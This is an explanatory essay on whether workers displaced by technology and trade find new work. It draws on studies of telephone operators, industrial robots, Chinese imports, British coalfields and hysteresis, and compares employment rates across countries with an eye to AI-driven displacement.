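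To find out whether displaced workers' earnings recover, economists compare their wage records with those of similar people who kept their jobs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s after at least six years with their employers. Six years later, these workers still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) used national Social Security records to add up men's losses over the decades after a layoff, giving less weight to distant years. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years.

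Some of this loss would occur even if jobs were plentiful. A steelworker with twenty years at one mill may have earned more than any other employer would pay him, because of a union contract or because he knew that mill's equipment. But the size of the loss also depends heavily on the state of the economy when he loses the job, so the lost premium can't be the whole explanation.

### The telephone operators

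Few of these layoffs can be traced to a particular machine. Those caused by the mechanical telephone exchange are an exception. AT&T installed these exchanges in over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. Connecting calls by hand had been one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T converted cities in different years, and James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used this in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) to compare young women's employment in cities before and after the change.

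Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them. They became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants and beauty parlours. But when Feigenbaum and Gross linked individual women from one census to the next, they found that women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or not working ten years later.

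This case supports both sides of the argument about AI. The economy created enough work for young women, even though much of the change took place during the Depression. But many of the new jobs went to women other than those displaced. The outcome also depended on machines not yet being able to do clerical work, and AI is now taking on that kind of work.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

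Industrial robots are a more recent test. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They could not simply compare places with many robots and places with few, because a factory might buy robots when it is doing well or when it is in trouble. So they predicted each zone's exposure from its earlier mix of industries:

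exposure of a zone = Σ (industry's share of the zone's jobs) × (growth in robots per worker in that industry in Europe)

The sum covers 19 industries and adjusts the growth in robots for each industry's growth. A zone that built cars in the 1970s scores high because European carmakers later bought many robots, regardless of local conditions.

Between 1993 and 2007, US industry added about one robot per thousand workers. Commuting zones with that much exposure ended up with employment rates 0.39 percentage points lower than zones with none, and wages 0.77% lower. The employment gap works out at about six jobs lost per robot. Robots replaced only some of these workers directly. Around a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing, and most of the others were in businesses such as building firms, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend.

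The zones that later got robots had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that robots simply went to places already in decline. Zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or other equipment did not lose jobs, so the damage seems particular to machines that take over workers' tasks. The main weakness is that the car industry's share of jobs explains two-thirds of the differences in exposure to robots. Anything else that hurt car towns during the study period could distort the result, although Acemoglu and Restrepo get similar estimates for the other industries.

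The job losses also shrank over time. When they extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that as pay in these places kept falling, some of the lost employment came back.

Germany uses more robots per worker than the United States, yet *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found no overall loss of jobs there. The study used the employment histories of nearly all German employees outside the civil service, grouped into 402 counties. Counties more exposed to robots lost factory jobs, about two per robot in an early version of the study, but gained as many in services.

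People already working in German factories were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. Most of the losses fell on young people starting work, because factories hired fewer of them. The reverse happened at the telephone exchanges, where existing workers lost out and later generations did well. German works councils, through which employees have a say in layoffs, may be part of the reason, but a study of one country can't establish that. The same machines can displace current workers in one country and reduce openings for school-leavers in another. A study that follows only people who lost jobs would miss the young people in Germany who were never hired.

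### Why a regional comparison cannot give the national effect

The local estimate of six jobs lost per robot can't be multiplied by the number of robots in the country to get national job losses, because robots also have effects outside the areas where they are installed. That calculation would give a mistaken total of about 750,000 US jobs lost by 2007.

Imagine a country with two towns of equal size. One makes cars, and it loses 8,000 jobs, including some in its shops, when its factories install robots. Cars become cheaper, and families in both towns spend the money they save on other things, which creates 3,000 jobs in each town.

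| | Car town | Other town | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost because of robots | −8,000 | 0 | −8,000 |
| Gained from cheaper cars | +3,000 | +3,000 | +6,000 |
| Total | −5,000 | +3,000 | −2,000 |

A researcher who compares the towns finds that the car town did worse by 8,000 jobs, which is four times the national loss. The gap would still be 8,000 if cheaper cars had created 4,000 jobs in each town, leaving no national loss, or 5,000 in each, for a national gain of 2,000. The comparison removes anything that affects both towns equally. This includes the jobs that cheaper goods create across the country and the effects of a central bank cutting interest rates when employment is weak.

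The regional gap can also understate the national loss. If the unemployed car workers used to buy furniture from the other town, that town loses jobs too, which narrows the gap.

To estimate the national effect from the local ones, researchers need a model of how places trade with each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by about 30%. They estimate a national fall in the employment rate of 0.2 points, about half the local figure, or 3.3 jobs per robot and 400,000 jobs in all. They are less confident in this estimate than in the local ones, though it changes little when they vary the assumptions within reason. The model leaves out any new kinds of work that robots may eventually create.

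Even if each of those 400,000 jobs had left one person permanently without work, those people would be less than half a percent of the 112 million American adults who were not working in October 2026. The figure covers only robots, so it leaves out the effects of other machines, such as computers in offices.

### Chinese imports and who got the new jobs

Imports affect workers in much the same way as machines. A factory town loses work, while people everywhere pay less for furniture and clothes. The growth of Chinese imports after 1990 was larger and faster than the spread of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that it lowered local employment rates by about one percentage point, 2.5 times the effect of robots.

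In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US commuting zones by how far their industries competed with Chinese goods. Zones that faced more competition lost manufacturing jobs, and more of their residents became unemployed or left the labour force. The economists attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. In a later review, *The China shock*, they discussed these losses alongside the benefits to consumers. In 2021 they reported that employment rates in the affected places were still depressed in 2019, although the growth in imports had levelled off around 2010.

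*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses government records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, and finds that most displaced workers did not recover even though their areas did. After 2010 the affected areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. Young adults and immigrants in their first US jobs took nearly all of the new jobs, and very few former factory workers moved into them. The newcomers were disproportionately Hispanic Americans, immigrants and women, and many had been children when the factories closed.

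These areas had more jobs than before, but Autor and colleagues also found that their employment rates stayed low. This can happen when the adult population grows. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults and 60,000 jobs. It loses 5,000 factory jobs and later gains 7,000 jobs in clinics and warehouses. If the adult population has meanwhile grown to 110,000, the employment rate has fallen from 60% to 56%, even though there are 2,000 more jobs. Something like this happened because the former factory workers stayed where they were. *Places versus People* found that fewer people moved out of the affected areas, and fewer moved in, whereas economists used to assume that people leave a place when its jobs go.

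This is the best evidence that the number of jobs can recover without helping displaced workers, but it does not show that those workers stopped working. According to Autor and colleagues, most of the original workers stayed in the labour market but never fully made up their lost earnings. Whether these places count as a success therefore depends on whether one looks at the number of jobs or at what happened to the original workers.

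The comparison is still between places, so employment rates are low relative to areas with less import competition. It can't show how many jobs cheaper imports created in the rest of the country.

### From lost routine work to non-participation

Robots and imports mostly affected factories. Computers also took over office jobs that follow set procedures, such as filing and bookkeeping. Economists call both the factory work and the office work "routine". In the United States, the share of prime-age adults in routine jobs fell from 42% in 1990 to 32% in 2018, according to *Disappearing Routine Occupations and Declining Prime-Age Labor Force Participation* (Tüzemen, 2019).

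Tüzemen, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, compared commuting zones that lost routine work at different rates between 1990 and 2016. To separate employers' needs from residents' choices, she predicted each zone's losses from the routine jobs it had at the start and how those jobs changed elsewhere in the country. For every ten routine jobs a zone lost, about five more prime-age residents were outside the labour force and about six fewer were employed. So other work replaced only around four of the ten. The effects fell on men and women without a degree and extended beyond manufacturing.

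These estimates depend a good deal on what she adjusts for. The effect on participation is nearly twice as large before she accounts for how many of a zone's prime-age residents had degrees, were born abroad or were women in the labour force at the start. The estimates also cover routine jobs that went abroad as well as those that went to computers.

Her estimates also show why regional results can't be scaled up to the whole country. Routine employment fell by 10 points nationally, which by her estimate for employment implies a fall of about 6 points in the prime-age employment rate. In her figures, that rate was 79.7% in 1990 and 79.6% in 2018. The rate for men fell from 89.1% to 86.2%, while more women went to work. Rising education and changes in women's lives helped to keep the total up, so this doesn't prove that technology did no harm. But the prime-age employment rate hardly changed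 while routine employment fell by a quarter relative to the population.

Tüzemen's earlier article, *Why Are Prime-Age Men Vanishing from the Labor Force?*, estimated that 1.9 million more prime-age men would have had jobs in 2016 if the mix of jobs had not shifted away from routine work since 1996. That would be almost 80% of the increase in non-participating men. The calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because it keeps the employment rate of men of each age and education at its 1996 level and counts the whole gap between that and actual 2016 employment as the effect of the changing job mix. It would have given the same answer if opioids or disability benefits had caused the entire decline in employment.

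*Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2017), by Guido Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, finds that most of the decline in routine work was among young and prime-age men with little education, who used to do manual jobs, and young and prime-age women with a middling education, who used to do clerical ones. The same groups accounted for much of the rise in people without work and in low-paid service jobs. But the paper's model, with automation as the only change, could not reproduce both the shift between occupations and the fall in employment. So something besides automation seems to have kept these people from working.

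It is not clear that most of them lost a job. Tüzemen cites a 2014 paper by the same three economists and Christopher Nekarda as evidence that most displaced middle-skill workers left the labour force for good. But much of that paper's explanation is that people who were unemployed or outside the labour force became less likely to move into routine jobs, and the young accounted for much of the change. As with the German factories, reduced hiring mattered as well as job losses.

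Lerch estimates that each US robot drives two people out of the labour force, which is roughly consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that each robot eliminates six local jobs. If both are right, about a third of the people who lose work because of a robot stop looking for it, and the rest are unemployed, at least for a time. This ratio is approximate because the studies use different methods.

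The pattern also appears outside the United States. Francesco Grigoli, Zsoka Koczan and Petia Topalova of the International Monetary Fund studied participation across advanced economies, using national figures and surveys of individuals. They found that automation reduced participation among prime-age and older people. But over the same three decades, better education, the growth of services and changes in policy brought many more women and older people into work, and these changes affected both groups more than automation did. Automation seems to have slowed the growth in participation but not stopped it.

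### British miners on sickness benefits

The former British coalfields are the clearest case of job losses appearing in the statistics as something other than unemployment. Britain closed most of its pits in the decade after the miners' strike of 1984–85. In a 1996 study, Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill traced what happened to men in the mining areas through the 1980s. The main change was that many more men were outside the labour force, and most of those said they were too ill to work. Beatty and Fothergill had expected a large increase in recorded unemployment instead.

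Mining damages people's lungs and joints, so many of the sickness claims were surely genuine. But miners had often worked with such injuries while the pits were open, and there were few lighter jobs nearby for men who could no longer do heavy labour. Sickness benefit also paid more than unemployment benefit and did not require them to look for work. Thousands of former miners in Yorkshire and South Wales were in the same position as Scott Alexander's imaginary factory worker.

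Beatty, Fothergill and Ryan Powell estimated that by the mid-2000s, other industries had replaced about 60% of the men's jobs lost in coal since 1981. That recovery was slow, but these villages were built around a single employer, and cheaper foreign coal and gas did as much as machinery to close the pits. The coalfields are therefore better evidence of how joblessness can be hidden than of how often mechanisation causes hidden joblessness.

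### Does retraining help?

If displaced workers could easily learn new jobs, much of this damage would be avoidable. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million spells of training under the main US government programme for job seekers. They rated each trainee's old job by how many of its tasks AI could potentially do. The exposed jobs were often in customer service, cashiering and office work. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job search.

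Trainees from jobs exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter (in 2010 dollars) than the workers they were matched with, a gain of about 15% on the roughly $10,000 a quarter the average trainee had been earning. Those who trained for another job with high AI exposure gained 29% less than those who trained for something more general. In a revised version, Hyman and colleagues estimate that exposed workers gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed occupations.

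These results are encouraging about pay, but they are weak evidence on whether training gets people back to work. The sample includes only people who had earnings in every quarter before and after the programme, so it leaves out anyone who trained and then found no work. Case workers also choose who is trained, and may pick the people they expect to succeed. The largest gains came in years when employers were very short of staff. In a slump, when many people apply for each job, a certificate might help one person get a job at another's expense.

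AI may also displace people faster than the economy can move them into new jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which only a limited number of displaced people can move into new jobs each year. When AI displaces more than that, the rest have to wait, and some give up. In the main scenario, about 35% of work is eventually automated. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% if most of the change takes 14.6 years, and 26% if it takes 4.4 years.

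Levy Yeyati set the model to match the share of leavers in the January 2024 displaced workers survey, so the 8% is not a prediction. He also had to assume how many people the economy could move each year. If it could move half as many, the shares would be 24% and 45%. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is right, evidence from technologies that took decades to spread will understate the harm from one that spreads in a few years.

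According to *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI score above the median on an index of how well they could cope with changing jobs. The index is a forecast based on workers' characteristics, and nobody has yet checked it against people who lost their jobs.

### Which version of the argument the evidence supports

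The evidence best supports the view that displaced people can find new jobs but the process works badly. The long losses of pay after layoffs, what happened to former telephone operators and the low employment rates in places hit by Chinese imports all fit this view. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that displaced people don't work again, since most of them do.

The claim that technological unemployment is hidden in the figures for retirement and illness is also partly true, but past displacement was probably too small to explain most non-participation. In a widely cited paper, Acemoglu, Autor and three co-authors estimate that Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. Adding 400,000 jobs lost to robots gives at most 2.8 million. If each lost job had kept one prime-age person out of the labour force until 2022, these losses would account for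 about 70% of the 3.9 million rise in prime-age non-participants since 1999. The true share must be much lower, because most displaced workers found other work and the estimate for imports leaves out many of the jobs that cheaper goods created.

These studies don't show that productivity gains leave an economy with too few jobs. But the people who coped best moved into work that the new machines or imports could not replace. Former factory towns gained clinics and warehouses, and women who would have been operators became typists. How well this applies to AI depends on how much work AI can't yet do, and on whether displaced workers can move into that work before AI can do it too.

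## Does the share of people without work fall when demand and policy change?

The argument about AI can also be tested on whole countries, not only on groups of displaced workers. If technology determined the share of adults without paid work, that share would not fall in a boom, because a boom doesn't remove any machines. It would also be similar in countries that use similar machines. The prime-age employment rate is the best measure for checking both predictions.

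### The argument about the jobless recovery

US unemployment rose from 5.0% to 10.0% in the Great Recession, the slump that came with the 2008 financial crisis. By 2013 profits and share prices had recovered, yet unemployment was still above 7% and prime-age participation was still falling. Many people concluded that companies had used the slump to replace workers with machines.

In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea that automation caused the unemployment after 2008. His main reason was that the financial system had failed that year, while automation had not suddenly sped up. Output per hour was also growing slowly, and it should have risen fast if machines had been replacing people at an unusual rate.

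He did not think the economy had run out of work either. Professional households once employed cooks and maids, and many would do so again if they could afford it. So something had to be keeping idle people from doing work that others wanted done. He suspected monetary policy, licensing, the legal risks of hiring, and tax and benefit rules that could take 70 cents or more of each extra dollar a poor family earned, though he gave no source for that figure. He also listed employers' reluctance to train beginners, and the economist Tyler Cowen's theory that employers avoid all the long-term unemployed because some would do more harm than good and employers cannot tell which ones.

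As a remedy, Yudkowsky preferred that the central bank target the level of nominal GDP, the total spending on what a country produces, at current prices. If the target is 5% growth and spending grows by only 4% one year, the bank aims for 6% the next, so that spending returns to its earlier path.

This remedy points to a gap in his diagnosis, because weak demand could explain more of the problem than he allowed. He wrote that US spending had regained its earlier level, and took the missing jobs as a sign that something else was wrong. But US nominal GDP was only about 14% higher in 2013 than in 2008, whereas five years of 5% growth would have made it 28% higher. Spending was therefore about a tenth below its old path. The population, wages and output per hour had all grown, so the 2008 level of spending could no longer employ the same share of adults.

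He also cited two countries that had done better. Australia's central bank kept spending growing steadily, and employment there did not drop. In Germany, unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012 after a series of labour reforms, although Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States.

A commenter on the essay replied that steady automation can have sudden effects. Companies may keep staff they no longer need until a slump gives them a reason to dismiss them. A machine that gets slightly cheaper every year may replace nobody until the year it becomes cheaper than a worker. The commenter added that the causes Yudkowsky suspected were old too, since New York's taxi medallions date from 1937. Cowen objected that British workers waited from the 1770s or 1780s until the 1840s for big wage gains from the new machines. Another reader answered that steam power had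 not spread widely until the 1830s.

Employment in later years is a test of the commenter's theory. If the slump had only revealed jobs that machines had already made unnecessary, and the people who lost those jobs could do no other work, employment would have stayed low however long the expansion lasted.

### What happened after 2013

These are annual averages from the household survey, except for the last row.

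| | Unemployment rate | Prime-age participation rate | Prime-age employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.6% | 83.0% | 79.9% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | 82.2% | 75.1% |
| 2013 | 7.4% | 81.0% | 75.9% |
| 2015 | 5.3% | 80.9% | 77.2% |
| 2019 | 3.7% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| 2023 | 3.6% | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| January 2026 | 4.3% | 84.1% | 80.9% |

By 2019 the prime-age employment rate was slightly higher than before the recession. In 2015 there was still good reason to be pessimistic. The rate was well below its 2007 level, and unemployment had nearly returned to normal partly because people had left the labour force. Over the next four years, prime-age participation rose by 1.6 points, or about two million people.

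The commenter's theory is a poor explanation of how many people work here. But routine jobs continued to decline, so automation may still have influenced which jobs came back.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis was only somewhat more accurate. Licensing, tax rules and the legal risks of hiring changed little between 2013 and 2019, yet employment recovered, so they cannot have been the main obstacle. Weak demand fits the record better. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its interest rate near zero until December 2015, then raised it slowly. It never adopted the target he wanted, and the recovery took about a decade. But workers may also have had time to retrain or move, so the timing alone doesn't prove that spending caused the recovery.

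Employment fell and recovered much faster in the pandemic. The Dangerous Economist (2026), a blog that tracks official data, puts the prime-age employment rate at 80.6% in January 2020 and 69.6% in April, a loss of nearly 14 million jobs in three months. The rate averaged 79.9% in 2022 and 80.7% in 2023, so it recovered in about three years.

Congress had approved about $5 trillion of pandemic support, several times what it spent after 2008. The recovery is weaker evidence for demand policy than it looks, because most people who lost jobs in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and could go back to the same employer. The support also contributed to inflation, which peaked at about 9% in 2022.

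Prime-age participation was 84.1% in January 2026, up from 83.5% a year earlier, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *January 2026 Employment Update* (2026). Scheid (2026), in *'Prime-age' Americans in workforce rise to 25-year high as jobs picture darkens*, described this as the highest rate in nearly 25 years. It fell in the summer and was back to 83.7% in September. Preston Mui, an economist at Employ America, told S&P Global that the strong job market of earlier years had probably drawn in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the workforce. He added that unemployment had been rising because demand for workers was no longer keeping up with supply.

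The prime-age employment rate does seem to have a ceiling, even in booms. The Dangerous Economist counts only six months since April 2001 in which the rate was as high as 80.9%. In the boom of 2000, about 18% of prime-age adults still had no paid work. That boom followed several years of fast productivity growth, which is evidence against the view that such growth must reduce employment.

The employment rate that prime-age men reach in booms has also fallen. CEPR (2026) puts their employment rate at 86.6% in January 2026, only 0.1 percentage points below its highest month since the pandemic. The rate was 89.1% in 1990 and returned to about that level in the boom of the late 1990s, but no expansion since 2000 has brought it back. As a result, about 1.6 million more men are without work than there would be at the 1990 rate. Comparing booms with slumps reveals little about causes that act over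 decades, and slow automation could be one of them.

### When a slump does lasting damage

Employment can stay low for years after a slump, even once spending has recovered. This effect, called hysteresis, means that employment depends on more than demand.

Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers brought the idea into the study of unemployment in 1986, in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*. Unemployment in the large European economies had risen from about 3% in the early 1970s to around 10%. In the usual theory, inflation keeps falling as long as unemployment is above its natural rate. But inflation had largely stopped falling, which implied that the natural rate had also risen to around 10%, and nobody could identify a change in technology or policy large enough to explain the rise.

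They suggested that the natural rate follows the actual rate. Suppose a union bargains for the 1,000 workers at a factory, and a recession costs 100 of them their jobs. The remaining 900 now choose the wage, and they ask for the highest one at which the factory will keep all 900. When orders recover, their pay goes up and the other 100 stay out of work. In the simplest version, with unexpected changes in demand as the only source of change:

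employment this year = employment last year + effect of unexpected changes in demand

So employment has no fixed level to return to. The same equation implies that an unexpected boom leaves employment higher afterwards, because the workers hired during it take part in the next wage bargain.

This explanation fits the heavily unionised Europe of the 1980s better than the United States, where about 6% of private-sector workers now belong to a union. But American slumps can also do lasting damage. *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (Yagan 2017) provided the evidence Abraham and Kearney used to link the 2007–09 recession to low employment in 2015.

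Yagan, an economist at Berkeley, wanted to separate the effects of the recession from those of national trends in technology and trade. Unemployment rose much more in Phoenix than in San Antonio, although companies in both cities could buy the same software and robots. He took a 2% sample of Americans from federal tax records and kept citizens aged 30 to 49 in 2007. He assigned each person the rise in unemployment between 2007 and 2009 in the area where they lived in January 2007, even if they later moved. Then he compared people of the same age, earnings and industry from areas with milder and more severe recessions.

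For each extra percentage point that the shock added to local unemployment, people were 0.39 percentage points less likely to have any paid work in 2015. The share of people with paid work was 1.7 points lower in the fifth of areas with the largest shocks than in the fifth with the smallest. Local unemployment rates had converged by then, so most of the extra people without work had left the labour force. The effect was largest for the lowest earners.

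Yagan found much the same result when he compared employees of the same retail chains, such as Walmart, who did similar jobs for similar pay in different places. This suggests the cause wasn't that hard-hit areas had more people whose skills were going out of date anyway. He also found that people's reluctance to move didn't explain the result. He could not separate the two remaining explanations, that people lost skills during long spells without work or that employers in those places still wanted fewer workers.

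Yagan extrapolated from local areas to the whole country and calculated that the recession caused 76% of the fall in working-age employment between 2007 and 2015. The version published in 2019 attributes over half of the fall to the recession, after adjusting for age. Both figures depend on the assumption that the recession's effects in one area, such as Phoenix, did not affect another, such as San Antonio. National totals for jobs lost to robots have the same weakness.

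Other evidence suggests that the damage fades. *Hysteresis in Employment among Disadvantaged Workers*, a study of less-educated men in different states, finds that the effects of past employment on later employment mostly disappear within three years. It also finds that a temporary period of unusually strong demand would bring these men only small gains. These results fit with Yagan's better than they first appear to, because US unemployment stayed above 7% until late 2013. Damage that lasted three more years would continue until 2016, a year after his data end. The study of less-educated men found that the recession's effect on them was still clearly negative in 2016.

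The national recovery after 2015 does not show that the people Yagan followed went back to work. They were 42 to 61 years old by 2019, and some of the jobs that raised the prime-age rate probably went to people who had been at school in 2008, as happened in the towns hit by Chinese imports. The OECD (2026), an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, also finds that most regions recover from local shocks, but the new jobs are typically in different activities and go to newcomers, while those who lost jobs rarely move elsewhere to find work.

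Some of today's non-participants may be out of the labor force because of past recessions, an effect called hysteresis. This weakens the case for blaming machines for their absence. Levin and Vidart's work on men's childhoods suggests that such effects could last for decades. But hysteresis also makes AI more worrying, because if AI displaced millions of people within a couple of years, some of them might never work again even if the economy soon created enough jobs.

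### Six countries with similar machines

The employment rates in this table are percentages of each age group. Rates with a decimal are for 2024, 2025 or early 2026. They come from OECD series in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, an online collection run by the St. Louis Fed, and, for the United States, from the two sources above. Whole-number rates are approximate. The last column gives rounded 2023 figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.

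| | All, 25–54 | Women, 25–54 | All, 55–64 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 88.1 | 83.0 | 80 | 420 |
| Sweden | 85.7 | 83 | 78 | 350 |
| Germany | 85.3 | 81 | 75 | 430 |
| United Kingdom | 85 | 80 | 65 | 120 |
| United States | 80.6 | 75.3 | 64 | 300 |
| Italy | 74.9 | 65 | 61.3 | 230 |

The share of prime-age people without work differs by 13 points between Japan and Italy, more than twice the change in the US share between the worst year of the slump and January 2026. If prime-age Americans were employed at the Swedish rate, about 6.6 million more would have jobs, and at the Japanese rate, nearly 10 million more would.

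Among the six countries in the table, those with more robots do not have lower employment rates. Japan and Germany have the most robots and two of the three highest employment rates. Six countries are a tiny sample, though, and a shortage of workers may lead companies to buy robots. The comparison can rule out the idea that robots determine how many people are without work, but it can't show that robots do no harm.

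Women account for most of the differences between countries. Their rates range from 65% to 83%, while men's range from about 84% in Italy to 93% in Japan. The United States fell from sixth among 22 rich countries for prime-age women's participation in 1990 to seventeenth in 2010. The economists Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn estimated in 2013 that other countries' more generous parental leave, childcare and rights to part-time work explained a little under a third of this relative decline. They also found that American women were more likely than women in the other countries to work full time and to be managers, so the policies may hold back women's careers.

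Differences within countries are larger still. According to the OECD, employment rates differ between regions by more than 20 percentage points in over half of its member countries. In Italy, about 70% of working-age people in the north have a job, compared with about 49% in the south, although both have the same pension system and labour law. National policy therefore can't explain everything either, and local industries, schooling and family customs must also matter.

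### Germany after its labour reforms

The German government introduced the Hartz reforms between 2003 and 2005. They loosened the rules on temporary work, reorganised the job centres, shortened unemployment benefit for older workers and cut payments to many of the long-term unemployed. Germany's prime-age employment rate rose from 77.4% in 2005 to 82.3% in 2012 and 85.3% in 2024, according to FRED.

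Economists disagree about how much of this the reforms caused. Michael Krause and Harald Uhlig estimated that the benefit cuts lowered unemployment by 2.8 percentage points, Tom Krebs and Martin Scheffel estimated 1.4 points, and Andrey Launov and Klaus Wälde found less than 0.1 points. Unemployment fell by about 6 points, so by these estimates the benefit cuts explain between almost none and almost half of the fall.

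Christian Dustmann and three co-authors argue that the more important change began in the mid-1990s, when unions and works councils started to accept lower pay and more flexible hours to keep factories in Germany. Employment also kept rising after Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, a change in the opposite direction. The reforms probably helped, but Yudkowsky gave them more weight than the later evidence supports.

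In 2009 the German economy shrank by more than 5%, about twice as much as the American one, but Germany's prime-age employment rate fell by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.3 points in the United States. German employers cut hours instead of jobs, and the government replaced part of the lost wages. Within two years the German rate was above its 2008 level.

The average German worker puts in about 1,340 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American. Multiplying these by the prime-age employment rates gives roughly 1,140 hours per prime-age adult in Germany and 1,450 in the United States. A defender of the argument about AI could say that Germany has shared a smaller amount of work among more people. A high employment rate therefore doesn't prove that work is plentiful, though Germany's lower hours don't prove a shortage either, since many Germans choose shorter hours and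 long holidays.

### Japanese women and older workers

In Japan, the prime-age employment rate rose from 80.5% in 2012 to 88.1% in 2025. Women's rate rose from 69.2% to 83.0%, according to FRED. Men's rate was already above 90%, so women account for about nine-tenths of the rise.

The longer record shows how much the state of the economy matters. In Japan, the rate for women rose from 51.7% in 1975 to 64.0% in 1991. It was no higher in 2002, after a decade of weak growth that followed the collapse of share and land prices. It then began to rise again, and Japanese companies kept buying machines throughout this period.

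From the end of 2012, Shinzo Abe's government in Japan combined a very large monetary expansion with policies aimed at women. It added more than half a million childcare places in five years and raised the pay that parents receive on leave. Women's employment rate had already grown by 0.46 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2012, and at that pace it would have reached about 75% in 2025. Policy might explain the rise beyond that, which is a little over half of the total since 2012. It probably explains less, because the working-age population was falling, which made employers keener to hire women, and more women were staying single or having no children. More than half of employed Japanese women have part-time, temporary or other non-regular jobs.

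Policy more plausibly explains the rise in employment among older workers. The government raised the pension age from 60 to 65 in steps, and from 2006 it required employers to offer work to staff beyond 60. The employment rate of people aged 60 to 64 rose from a little over 50% in 2005 to about 74% in 2023. Better health and a shortage of younger workers also helped.

The same thing happened across the rich world. In Italy, where governments also raised the pension age, the employment rate at ages 55 to 64 rose from under 30% in 2000 to 61.3% in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED. The OECD (2025) attributes the rise to later retirement ages and rising education, but notes that employment still drops quickly from age 60. In the OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026), older workers account for about two-thirds of the rise in the average employment rate between early 2024 and early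 2026.

This is probably the best evidence that the amount of work isn't fixed. Governments kept millions of people in the labour force for several more years, and employers found work for most of them. It is less clear whether anyone else lost out as a result. The employment rate of people aged 15 to 24 fell over the same two years, though not necessarily because of this.

### Long-term sickness in Britain

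In Britain, by contrast, the number of people aged 16 to 64 outside the labour force because of long-term sickness rose from about 2.1 million in 2019 to about 2.8 million in 2024. The increase equals 1.6% of that age group. Common explanations include long waits for hospital treatment and worse mental health, especially among the young.

Benefit rules may also contribute. In 2024 a single person whom assessors found too ill to look for work received about twice the basic payment of an unemployed person and had no duty to apply for jobs. Former coal miners faced a similar choice between benefits in the 1980s. The government cut the extra payment for illness for most new claimants in April 2026, so researchers should eventually be able to tell how much the money mattered.

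Some of the increase comes from how people are classified. The state pension age for women rose from 60 to 66 between 2010 and 2020, and a woman of 63 who would once have said she was retired may now say she is ill. The survey's reliability is also in doubt, since fewer than one in five of the households it approached responded at its low point in 2023. The Resolution Foundation, a London think tank, compared the survey with tax records and concluded that it was missing several hundred thousand workers.

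Neither problem explains why more people are claiming sickness and disability benefits. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, another London research body, found in 2024 that most comparable countries had not had a similar rise. Those countries went through the same pandemic and use the same technology, so the rise is more likely due to British health care and benefits than to technology. Nobody has established how much health care and benefits each contributed.

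### Young people in southern Europe

In 2013 unemployment among people under 25 was about 58% in Greece, 55% in Spain and 40% in Italy. These rates are shares of the labour force, which excluded most people of that age because they were studying. In Italy only about 27% of the age group were working or looking for work, so the unemployed were 11% of the age group. The share of Italians aged 15 to 29 who were neither working nor in education or training is more informative, and it fell from about 26% in 2014 to about 15% in 2024.

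Demand in these countries had fallen sharply in the euro crisis of 2010–12. They shared the euro, so they could not cut interest rates or devalue, and their governments were cutting spending. Young workers lost their jobs first because many were on temporary contracts, which employers could let expire, while permanent staff were expensive to dismiss.

Employment recovered when spending did. Youth unemployment has since dropped to about 25% in Spain and about 20% in Greece and Italy. Italy's prime-age employment rate rose from 70.2% in 2021 to 74.9% in 2025, according to FRED. The OECD lists Italy, Greece, Portugal and Spain among the countries with the fastest employment growth over the past two years. Emigration and smaller generations of young people also lowered the number looking for work.

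Changes in demand explain the rise and fall, but not why youth unemployment in Italy was already around 20% in 2007, as it is again now. Contract rules are probably part of the reason. Since Spain restricted temporary contracts in 2022, the share of employees on them has fallen from about a quarter to about a sixth. In Italy, the weak links between schools and employers may matter as much, as may the poor economy of the south, and new contract rules would not change either.

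### What the test leaves open

These recoveries show that technology does not set a fixed number of people without work. They are weaker evidence about AI, because in each one employers had work that only people could do. When Japanese families had more money and more elderly relatives, they needed more care workers, and no machine could do the job. A later pension age kept Germans employed because their employers still had work for them. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, higher spending might buy more AI services, and benefit cuts or more childcare places would add job seekers without adding jobs.

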